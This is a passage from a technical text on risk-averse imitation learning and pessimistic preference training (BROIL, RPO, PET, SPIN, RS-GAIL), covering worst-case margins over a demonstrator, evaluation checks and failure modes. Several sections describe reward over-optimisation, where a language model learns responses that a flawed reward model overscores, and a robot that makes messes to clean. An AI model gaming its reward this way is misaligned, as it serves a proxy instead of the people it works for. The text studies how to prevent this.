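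Reacher is a clearer example of hedging. None of the demonstrations entered the uncertain region, so its weight in the posterior ranged from −1 to +1. The mean weight happened to be positive, and the policy trained on it spent 13.5 steps there. The PG-BROIL policy mostly stayed out and spent about as long on the target as the other policy did. The demonstrator's count for the region is zero, so subtracting the baseline would not change that weight's contribution, and the margin form should hedge against it in the same way. The variation between episodes was large, though, and Javed and colleagues trained with only three random seeds.

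In Boxing, the score is the number of hits landed minus the number received. PG-BROIL averaged 23.9, with a standard deviation of 13.5, while the other five methods averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. The mean and most likely rewards both put a high weight on hitting the opponent and did not account for the risk of being hit. This task is the best evidence of the three that hedging can improve true performance, because it has an objective score, but choosing the best λ favours PG-BROIL.

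Javed and colleagues suggest that the margin form might reduce gradient noise, but they report no runs with it. Any such benefit would have to come from better choosing which hypotheses get extra weight. For now, stronger experimental support for relative comparisons comes from work on uncertain dynamics, such as Cheng and colleagues' work with a hopping robot.

### Choosing a criterion

A designer can quickly check whether the choice matters by computing the demonstrator's estimated return, wᵢ · μ̂_E, for every sampled reward. If these returns are nearly equal, the two forms will nearly agree and the simpler return form is enough. If they vary widely, the designer needs to know why. Variation that comes from arbitrary constants, or from penalties that no policy can avoid, should not affect the decision, and the margin form removes it.

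The return form is appropriate when the zero point is real, provided that the prior puts all the hypotheses in the same units. For example, a company may go bankrupt if its losses exceed a certain amount, even if its previous manager would have lost more. The return form is also the natural choice when no demonstrations exist. Brown and colleagues used it for their factory maintenance problem, where the agent had only a prior over costs. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced a part because the average cost of waiting was low, and it hedged only at lower values of λ.

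Using the demonstrator as the baseline makes most sense when it is competent. A poor demonstrator sets a low standard, which may be lowest under the rewards that matter. If the demonstrator in the four-policy example earned −20 under r2 instead of 2, the shortcut would have margins of +10 and +19, giving it the best worst case. The shortcut's return under r2 would still be −1, the lowest of the three alternatives. If the designer knows the demonstrator is poor, a better baseline is a more competent controller or the best policy for each reward.

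The reward also has to be ambiguous, and mistakes have to be serious. Otherwise the agent can maximise its mean return. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that finds a new pattern on the floor. The car should give much more weight to the reward hypotheses under which it does badly, so how it measures a bad outcome matters more.

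Comparing with a demonstrator can also prevent too much caution. Brown and colleagues warn that a car that plans only for unlikely dangers might never merge onto a busy motorway. If the demonstrators merge, waiting forever has a negative margin under every reward in which arriving is worth the risk. An agent that optimises only for worst-case return might wait anyway to avoid a small chance of a crash.

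None of this helps if the demonstrations come from a different situation, because the baseline may then be unattainable or far too easy. In the Reacher demonstrations, for instance, the uncertain region was never near the target, so their average time on target might not be achievable when the region blocks the way. If new demonstrations are not available, the designer can use the return form with a reference point that still makes sense in the new setting, such as stopping safely.

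A designer with a competent demonstrator and a real limit on losses can require both that the CVaR of the return stay above the limit and that the CVaR of the margin be at least zero. If the baseline is attainable but no policy meets both requirements, the demonstrator's level of performance is incompatible with the limit, and the designer has to decide which one to relax.

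## Using demonstrations as the reference in language-model training

For a language model, we can treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as the action. Each episode is then a single decision with return r(x, y). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give high probability to responses written by people or stronger models. This is behavioural cloning, and it minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over those responses.

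Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. They use the same preference formula as Bayesian REX, known as the Bradley–Terry model, which for β = 1 simplifies to

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Further training then raises the language model's average score under the fitted reward. The reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those the raters compared, so a language model trained against it for long enough learns to produce responses that score too highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this over-optimisation. Training against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the language model's score under a more accurate one. The same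 happened with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Why pessimism needs a reference response

Raters' choices set no lower limit on a response's reward, so a cautious developer cannot score each response by the lowest reward that fits those choices. Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 73% of the time. Since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, but the rewards could be 1 and 0 or −99 and −100. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any predicted preference, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

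The lowest reward for A that fits the data is therefore minus infinity. A limit on the size of rewards would prevent this, but A's score would then depend on the limit. The difference between the rewards for A and B is 1 in every case, so a pessimistic estimate has to compare A with another response to the same prompt. Every policy gives exactly one response per prompt, so the constant always cancels when two policies are compared.

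### Maximising the lowest plausible margin

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a baseline policy π_B for this comparison. Their objective is

max over π, min over r, of { η ( E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y_B) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r) }

where y comes from the learner and y_B from the baseline. L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices, so it is large for rewards that fit them badly. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the learner's responses, and π_ref is the model before preference training.

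The first term is the margin over the baseline. As in Cheng and colleagues' method for offline control, an opponent chooses the reward to make this margin small, subject to a penalty for contradicting the data. The penalty is small for lowering the reward of a kind of response that no rater has seen, but much larger for lowering the reward of a response that beat the baseline in 900 out of 1,000 comparisons. With a larger η, the opponent sacrifices more fit to the data to reduce the margin.

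Because the learner can copy the baseline, its true margin again has a lower limit. If the opponent's set contains the true reward r*, the margin is at least

−β KL(π_B ‖ π_ref) − (L(r*) − min L) / η

The second term measures how much worse the true reward fits the data than the best-fitting reward. With the settings Liu and colleagues recommend, both terms shrink like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons.

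Their theorem also limits the learner's shortfall against policies other than the baseline, provided the data cover those policies' responses well enough. The coverage term is zero when the learner is compared with the baseline, so the learner needs good coverage only to compete with something better than the baseline.

However, the constants in the theorem are very large. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 5, so that raters would choose the best response over the worst 99.3% of the time. With 60,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the theorem's upper bound on the shortfall is at least 97, even though the shortfall can't exceed 5.

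### How the imitation loss arises

This objective looks hard to optimise, but Liu and colleagues reduce it to two ordinary training losses. They first exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward r, the best policy then has a known formula:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z_r(x)

Z_r(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the policy's reward minus its KL penalty averages β log Z_r(x). What remains is to minimise

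η E[ β log Z_r(x) − r(x, y_B) ] + L(r)

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z_r(x)

Substituting this for r(x, y_B) cancels log Z_r(x) and leaves −β log π_r(y_B | x), plus a term that does not depend on r. In L(r), β log Z_r(x) is a constant for each prompt, so it cancels there too. The final objective is

min over π of { ηβ E[ −log π(y_B | x) ] + L( β log(π/π_ref) ) }

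The first term is the SFT loss on the baseline's responses. The second is the loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

Without the baseline, the objective would still contain β log Z_r(x). Computing it requires a sum over all possible responses, and the opponent could lower it without limit by subtracting a constant from the reward.

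Swapping the maximum and minimum may not be valid for a set of neural networks of fixed size, because such a set generally does not contain all mixtures of its members. The guarantee therefore does not automatically apply to the practical algorithm.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of the imitation loss with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only data point is that a rater preferred a to b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, no matter how the model divides the rest between a and c. An even split is therefore optimal for DPO, but its average true reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the starting model. Adding the imitation loss, −log π(a), to the DPO loss makes the model always answer a.

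### Results with 7-billion-parameter models

The baseline in the experiments was the preferred response in each comparison. Liu and colleagues repeated two public training recipes for Zephyr chat models, one based on Mistral-7B with about 60,000 prompts and one based on Gemma-7B with a smaller dataset. For the main comparison, they kept DPO's settings and added only the imitation loss. GPT-4 judged the responses for the first three measures in each recipe.

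| Recipe and measure | RPO | DPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: wins against starting model | 79.0% | 77.3% | – |
| Mistral: MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.38 | 7.28 | 5.09 |
| Mistral: AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 | 23.3% | 21.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma: wins against starting model | 71.7% | 67.3% | – |
| Gemma: MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.92 | 7.69 | 7.27 |
| Gemma: AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 | 15.5% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
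| Gemma: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 49.9% | 45.3% | 45.4% |

The AlpacaEval figures correct for the judge's bias towards long answers. The mathematics test used a variant that averages the imitation loss over the length of the response. The probability of the preferred responses fell steadily during DPO training but stayed notably higher with RPO, as the theory predicts.

The gains in quality are less certain. In direct comparisons, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time with the Mistral recipe and 54% with Gemma. Each figure comes from 150 examples, and 56% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. None of the tests compares the trained model with the preferred responses, so they do not show whether it reached the baseline in the theoretical guarantee.

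### Why a KL penalty is not a performance guarantee

Standard RLHF also uses an existing policy as a reference. It maximises the learned reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is the starting model. The optimal policy does at least as well as the starting model under the learned reward, since copying the starting model incurs no penalty. But the objective includes only one of the rewards that fit the data, so the policy may do worse than the starting model under the true reward.

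The KL divergence from the starting model measures how far a policy has moved, not whether it has improved. In the example with three responses, the policy that splits evenly between a and c has a divergence of 0.86 and is worse than the starting model. The policy that always answers a has a divergence of 0.80 and is the best possible.

A small enough divergence does limit the damage. If true rewards lie in a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality limits the loss to R√(KL/2). This limit is a tenth of the range at a divergence of 0.02, but it reaches the whole range at a divergence of 2 and is then no longer informative.

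A small divergence also doesn't ensure that the training achieves anything. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size increases. Suppose the starting model gives a worthless response with probability 10⁻¹², and the reward model scores it at 1,000,000. A policy that gives this response once in a thousand times gains 1,000 in average learned reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02, but its true quality hardly changes. Bounded rewards or errors with lighter tails prevent this failure.

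Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that the penalty can also be too strict, because it rules out good policies that are far from the data.

### Later methods and tests

Their alternative, PET, makes the reward model itself pessimistic. In each round, the current reward model selects the best of n responses. Training then lowers the scores of the selected responses relative to those of responses from a reference policy, while a second loss keeps the reward model consistent with the raters' choices. Afterwards, the language model can maximise this reward without a KL penalty.

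On a standard summarisation dataset, best-of-n sampling beat the human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% with PET. This test compares the policy with a demonstrator more directly than the tests of RPO did, and the policy still lost more often than it won. PET's theory does not guarantee that the policy will match the human writers, though, because its reference is usually a model trained to imitate the responses in the dataset. When Xu and colleagues fully optimised the language model against PET's reward, it generally performed as well as or better than models trained with RPO and DPO.

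*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method of Cheng and colleagues more directly. A critic searches for a reward that fits the preferences but gives the current policy a low average margin over reference responses. The policy then moves a limited distance towards responses with a higher reward, and the two steps repeat. As in BROIL, the pessimism applies to the policy's average, so mixing responses can still reduce risk. The experiments use the average over the preferred and rejected responses as the reference, which is easier to beat than the preferred responses alone.

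The most recent independent test of RPO comes from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, which introduced the ensemble method PEPO. With DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping when the validation loss was lowest did not select the best model. The table gives each method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after its best number of passes. χ²PO is another pessimistic variant of DPO.

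| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The paper attributes PEPO's lead to the data. A pool of language models, including GPT-4, generated the responses, and developers do not know the probabilities those models assign to their words. According to the paper, the two competing methods' guarantees do not hold when these probabilities are unknown. This claim seems too strong for RPO, because its imitation loss needs only samples of the preferred responses, which the dataset contains.

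A more serious problem for RPO may be that a small model can assign very low probability to GPT-4's responses. If each of a response's 300 tokens (words or parts of words) is on average e times less likely under the starting model than under the baseline, KL(π_B ‖ π_ref) is 300. With 60,000 comparisons and the recommended β of 1/√N, this divergence alone would allow a shortfall of 1.2.

PEPO also outperformed DPO on a model with 34 billion parameters, but the comparison with RPO used only the two smaller models. Both are much smaller than today's leading systems, so it is unclear how much the imitation loss would help in those systems.

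### Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

Preference data are not always available. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that few tasks have answers that a program can verify, and that demonstrations can provide richer information than preferences. A developer who has only demonstrations can make preference pairs by treating the demonstrations as the preferred responses and the model's own responses as the rejected ones.

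Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call their version of this SPIN. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model p_t writes a response y′ to every prompt in the demonstration data.
2. Training looks for a reward f that scores the demonstrations y above the model's responses y′. In other words, it looks for a reward under which the current model has a poor margin.
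3. The next model maximises f minus λ times its KL divergence from p_t.

The rearrangement used for DPO gives f = λ log(p_{t+1}/p_t), so the last two steps merge into one. The result is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the winner and the model's response as the loser. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the update is

p_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) × ( p_data(y | x) / p_t(y | x) )^(1/λ)

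where p_data is the demonstrator's distribution. If the demonstrator gives one of two responses 80% of the time and the current model 50%, the next model gives it 67% of the time at λ = 2 and 80% at λ = 1.

Chen and colleagues prove that the process converges only when the model's distribution matches the demonstrator's. Copying the demonstrator is the best worst-case policy, as in other games where the reward can take either sign. They acknowledge that matching the demonstrator caps the model's performance.

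SPIN can still improve a model that has not yet reached the ceiling. Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone SFT on 200,000 dialogues, and reused 50,000 of the prompts. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, including gains of 2.66 in the first round and 1.32 in the second. Further passes of ordinary SFT added less than 1 point. By the second round, the model also outscored one trained by DPO on about 62,000 additional preferences. The benchmarks test skills such as mathematics and factual accuracy, not how closely the model matched its demonstrator, an OpenAI model.

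Inverse reinforcement learning for language models uses the same contrast between demonstrations and the model's responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version whose objective is the SFT loss with the added requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence with restricted cloning applies here because each new token extends the text deterministically. The advantage over SFT must therefore come from restricting the rewards. The survey instead explains this advantage by citing cloning's quadratic error bound, an argument that Foster and colleagues weakened for deterministic experts.

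*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward to a small set of features of the whole response. A simple classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the model's responses using these features, and its output becomes the reward. The paper reports improvements from using this reward to choose among sampled responses and for reinforcement learning, both with and without earlier SFT. Developers can inspect such a reward more easily than a large neural network. But the reward depends only on the chosen features, so a response can be worse than the demonstration in some other way without receiving a lower reward.

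## Checking the policy and recognising failure

The training score uses the same reward hypotheses and recordings that shaped the policy, so it is likely to overstate how well the policy performs. Before deployment, a designer should examine the individual margins behind the score, vary the assumptions that produced them, and test the policy on evidence not used in training.

### Four checks before deployment

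The simplest check is to calculate the margin under each sampled reward and sort the results, as Brown and colleagues did with 2,000 samples. The lowest margins are worth examining individually, because the reward weights that produce them show which features put the policy at risk. Newly drawn rewards are better for this check, because BROIL's linear program picks the policy that scores best on its own sample, so the tail of that sample will usually look better than the tail of the posterior. The problem is worse at α = 0.99 than at α = 0.95, because the tail contains fewer samples.

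The designer can then estimate the posterior probability that the policy is worse than the demonstrator as the share of margins that are negative. With 60 negative margins out of 2,000, the estimate is 3%, give or take about 0.75 percentage points if the samples are independent. MCMC samples are usually correlated, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The share doesn't measure how large the losses are, so the designer also needs the CVaR.

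Both numbers depend on β and on the prior. Suppose two recordings on the tiled floor show the detour and a third shows the direct route across the red tile. The penalty for red is 1, 2.5 or 10, with equal prior probability, and the learner always takes the detour. The learner's margin over the demonstrator is then −0.24, +0.21 or +2.46 respectively, so it does worse only if the penalty is 1.

| Assumptions | Posterior probability of a negative margin |
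|---|---|
| β = 5, equal prior probabilities | 1.6% |
| β = 5, prior probability of 80% for a penalty of 1 and 10% for each of the others | 11% |
| β = 1, equal prior probabilities | 32% |

A designer who tolerates a 5% chance of doing worse would accept this policy only under the assumptions in the first row. To repeat the check with other settings, the designer needs new reward samples but doesn't have to retrain the policy.

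The last check uses recordings that the designer kept out of both the posterior and the baseline. If recomputing μ̂_E from them turns a positive margin negative, the apparent improvement was too small to distinguish from noise in the baseline. The designer can also compare the demonstrator's actions in these recordings with the posterior's predictions. Frequent actions with low predicted probability suggest that β is too high or that a feature is missing. Measuring how often the learner's actions match the demonstrator's is less useful, because a policy that improves on the demonstrator has to act differently in some states.

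If the designer can neither simulate the policy nor safely run it, off-policy evaluation can estimate its feature counts from the demonstrator's recordings. Each recording gets the weight

Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_E(aₜ | sₜ)

and the weighted average of the recorded feature totals estimates μ_π. High-confidence versions also calculate a lower limit on performance. Such methods inspired the work of Brown and Niekum, although they normally require observed rewards. With a linear reward, feature counts can take the place of rewards, and one estimate then serves for every hypothesis.

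The weights become extreme in long tasks. Suppose the learner always takes the action that the demonstrator takes 90% of the time. Over 50 steps, only about one recording in 194 matches the learner throughout. That recording gets a weight of 194 and the others get zero, so a few dozen recordings would probably be useless. The designer must also estimate π_E, and the method cannot evaluate actions that the demonstrator never takes. The method therefore best suits short tasks and policies that differ from the demonstrator's in only a few states.

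### A probabilistic bound on the loss

An estimate from a finite sample of rewards can be too optimistic by chance. Brown and Niekum allow for this with a bound that takes three steps:

1. Sample N rewards from the posterior.
2. Calculate the policy's loss under each reward and sort the losses from smallest to largest.
3. Report the loss at position k, where k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

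For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, the bound is the 1,916th loss, slightly further into the tail than the 1,900th. At α = 0.99 it is the 1,987th. With only 100 samples at α = 0.99, the formula requires the 101st loss, so the sample is too small to give a bound.

Brown and Niekum measure loss as optimal regret but note that other measures work too. With baseline regret, a policy passes at α = 0.95 if the 1,916th smallest of the 2,000 values is zero or lower, so at most 84 margins can be negative. A policy with 100 negative margins, exactly 5%, would fail.

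They also tested whether the bound could rank three driving policies after a single demonstration of 100 steps. The demonstrator avoided other cars and changed lanes at random. For comparison, they calculated a worst-case bound, the largest gap between the policy and the demonstration in any one feature.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound (α = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
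| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The probabilistic bound ranked the policies correctly, while the worst-case bound ranked the safest policy last. A car is always in a lane but rarely collides, so the safest policy's tendency to drive in the right lane produced the largest gap. The demonstration made it unlikely that lanes mattered more than collisions, but the worst-case bound does not take likelihood into account.

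On the 200 random grids described earlier, the true loss was within the bound at α = 0.95 in 98% of trials. But those demonstrations were perfect, and the confidence level covers only sampling error, not a wrong model of the demonstrator.

### Asking for more demonstrations

If the bound is too high, the agent can ask for more demonstrations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds on Brown and Niekum's bound and chooses queries to reduce the policy's value at risk. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses similar bounds to decide when the agent can stop asking. One of its two stopping rules limits normalised optimal regret, and the other requires a minimum percentage improvement over a baseline policy, which is closer to a test of the margin. In a user study, robots reached the performance users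 wanted without needing perfect demonstrations or too many of them.

A more recent method, from *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), guarantees that the questions will eventually be enough to find a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) policy. This means that the policy's optimal regret is at most ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The demonstrator's optimal regret cannot be negative, so such a policy has a margin of at least −ε with the same probability.

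In each state, their agent compares its current action with every alternative and asks whether the alternative is no better, slightly better, or better by at least ε(1 − γ). It then requests a demonstration from the starting state that it expects to provide the most information about these comparisons. The proof that this works has three steps:

1. If no policy meets the target yet, there is a state where the agent's action has a probability of at least δ/S of being worse than the best one by ε(1 − γ) or more, where S is the number of states.
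2. The agent always takes the action most likely to be optimal, so with A actions that action also has a probability of at least 1/A of being right. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would behave differently in the two cases, so watching one provides at least a certain minimum of information.
3. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so it needs only a finite number of queries on average.

For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, β = 4, ε = δ = 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the theorem's upper limit is about 1.5 trillion queries. In an experiment on a grid of this size, a version of the method that gives more weight to states the agent visits often met the target within 50 queries. The theorem instead covers the unweighted rule, which did about as well as the 2019 method.

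The guarantee is still useful because it rules out the agent getting stuck, as happened with an earlier rule. Under that rule, the agent requested demonstrations where the demonstrator's actions were hardest to predict. One test grid had a "jail" cell where every action had the same result, so the demonstrator's choices there stayed random however much the agent learned. The agent requested a demonstration from the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

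The 2019 method can also lead the agent to ask about the wrong decision. Suppose an agent makes two decisions in a row, each between two actions, without knowing which action is right. The first decision is worth +2 or −2, and the second +10 or −10. The loss at risk is larger from the first state because it includes both decisions, so the agent asks about the first. With a discount of 0.9 and episodes equally likely to start in either state, the answer reduces expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the second decision would have reduced it to 1. Even so, the method roughly matched the new ones on a grid where episodes could start anywhere, and Bajgar and colleagues consider it a strong option.

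The new guarantee requires a known β, known dynamics and a finite number of states, and all the tests used grids. A designer should be careful about adding the new recordings to μ̂_E, because they begin where the agent was uncertain, which may not be where it normally starts.

### Five ways to fail

**A poor demonstrator sets a low standard.** A policy can beat such a demonstrator under every sampled reward and still be bad. This shows up as a large margin combined with a large optimal regret. For example, if the demonstrator falls 20 short of the best possible return, a policy with a margin of +8 still falls 12 short. A high β can hide the problem, because a high β means assuming that the demonstrator made few mistakes, which favours rewards that make poor behaviour look good. Independent ratings of the finished task are therefore better evidence. The remedy is to use a better baseline or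 also require a minimum return.

**The true reward lies outside the hypotheses.** Suppose a kitchen robot has a reported margin of +0.5, but it spills three more drinks per episode than the demonstrator. Each spill costs 1, and spills are not a feature. The true margin is then

0.5 − 3 × 1 = −2.5

It would be negative for any penalty above about 0.17 per spill. Drawing more rewards or changing β cannot reveal the problem, because no hypothesis includes spills. Brown and colleagues mention a similar failure, in which a vacuuming robot learns that collecting dirt is good and makes messes to clean up.

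Behaviour that none of the hypotheses explains can suggest that the reward is missing a feature, as when a demonstrator carries full glasses slowly but every sampled reward favours speed. The designer can also compare the learner and the demonstrator on outcomes that the reward omits. The remedy is to add the missing feature and infer the reward again. If the recordings include the number of spills, the designer can instead require the robot to spill no more than the demonstrator. The margin is then at least +0.5 as long as spills are harmful, however severe the harm.

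**The posterior is overconfident.** At β = 50, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the best action more than 100 times as often as an action worth 0.1 less. If a real demonstrator makes such mistakes regularly, the posterior shifts towards rewards under which those actions are good choices. Brown and Niekum tested this with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. At β = 50, their bound was often lower than the true loss. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case bound.

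The bound became tighter as β rose, even when it was wrong, so a narrow range of margins doesn't show that the bound is accurate. Surprises in the held-out recordings and results that change with β are better warning signs. The designer can reduce β, though this makes the policy more cautious, or try to estimate it. Brown and Niekum cite a method that learns β from many demonstrations of varying quality, but they leave open how to learn it from a few similar ones.

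**The new environment has situations that no demonstration covers.** The margins then depend heavily on the prior. A designer can check for this by measuring how much of the learner's occupancy falls on states or features absent from the recordings. Another sign is a margin that changes with the prior but hardly at all with β, since β affects only how the agent interprets the recordings. If the prior is concentrated near zero, the margins will not reveal the problem.

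The best remedy is to demonstrate the missing situation. For driving, Bajgar and colleagues suggest asking a person to drive in a simulator, which would avoid the danger of a real demonstration. If nobody can demonstrate it, the designer can make the agent stop or hand over control when the situation arises.

**A positive λ removes the guarantee.** In the four-policy example, the shortcut has a BROIL score of +2.85 at α = 0.95 and λ = 0.5 even though its CVaR is negative, so the designer should check the CVaR separately. If it is negative, the designer can fix this by lowering λ or requiring a CVaR of at least zero.

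If the CVaR is still negative at λ = 0, the estimated baseline may be unattainable or the training may have failed. Running the same checks on a behavioural clone can help distinguish these cases. If the clone has a higher CVaR than the trained policy, training failed to find a better policy.

### Rare disasters under a known reward

A policy that avoids all five failures can still cause rare disasters, because the margin compares averages over episodes. Suppose the demonstrator earns 10 in every episode, while the learner earns 12 in 99 episodes out of 100 and −100 in the other. The learner's average is 10.88, so its margin is +0.88. If these returns are the same under every reward hypothesis, BROIL's CVaR is also +0.88, because it averages over the worst hypotheses, not the worst episodes. Over the worst 5% of episodes, the learner averages −10.4 and the demonstrator averages 10.

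Researchers have studied this chance risk separately, mostly by extending GAIL. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) ran GAIL policies on simulated robots and found that very high-cost episodes were often more common than with the expert. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds a penalty for the CVaR of the learner's cost per episode, using the discriminator's output as the cost. Over the worst 10% of episodes, RAIL's average cost was lower than GAIL's in all five tasks and lower than the expert's in three. But Santara and colleagues ran only 50 episodes per policy, so each average depends on about five.

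Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that RAIL compares the learner's risk with the expert's average performance. Their alternative, RS-GAIL, minimises the average cost while requiring the learner's CVaR to be no worse than the expert's. Because the expert's cost function is unknown, an opponent chooses it, as in GAIL.

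Matching averages is not enough to meet this condition. If one driver brakes hard once on every trip, and another brakes hard ten times on one trip in ten, they average the same number of hard brakes per trip, but the second driver's worst trips are much worse. Lacotte and colleagues similarly prove that if the learner's and expert's occupancies can be up to a distance d apart, their CVaRs can differ by d/(1 − α) or more, which is 20d at α = 0.95.

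They also ran GAIL with the same code as Santara and colleagues but did not find the same poor performance in the tail. They were not surprised, because the simulated robots had no randomness apart from the policy's own choices. After they added noise to four control tasks, RS-GAIL had the best CVaR in all of them, but they report that its overall advantage was statistically significant only when they averaged the ten best policies from the end of each run, which an imitation learner could not select without knowing the true cost. The tail also covered the worst 30% of episodes, so the experiments are weak evidence about rare disasters.

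RS-GAIL also needs more demonstrations than GAIL, because only the expert's worst episodes show what the tail looks like. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations and report that the original GAIL experiments used between 1 and 20.

Neither method replaces BROIL. Javed and colleagues see no clear way to adapt them to uncertainty about the reward, so a designer worried about both risks has to check each separately. Checking chance risk means looking at the distribution of returns across episodes under each plausible reward, which can take many test runs. A policy that causes a disaster once in 1,000 episodes has a 74% chance of causing none in 300. To show with 95% confidence that disasters are rarer than one in 1,000, the designer needs about 3,000 episodes without one.
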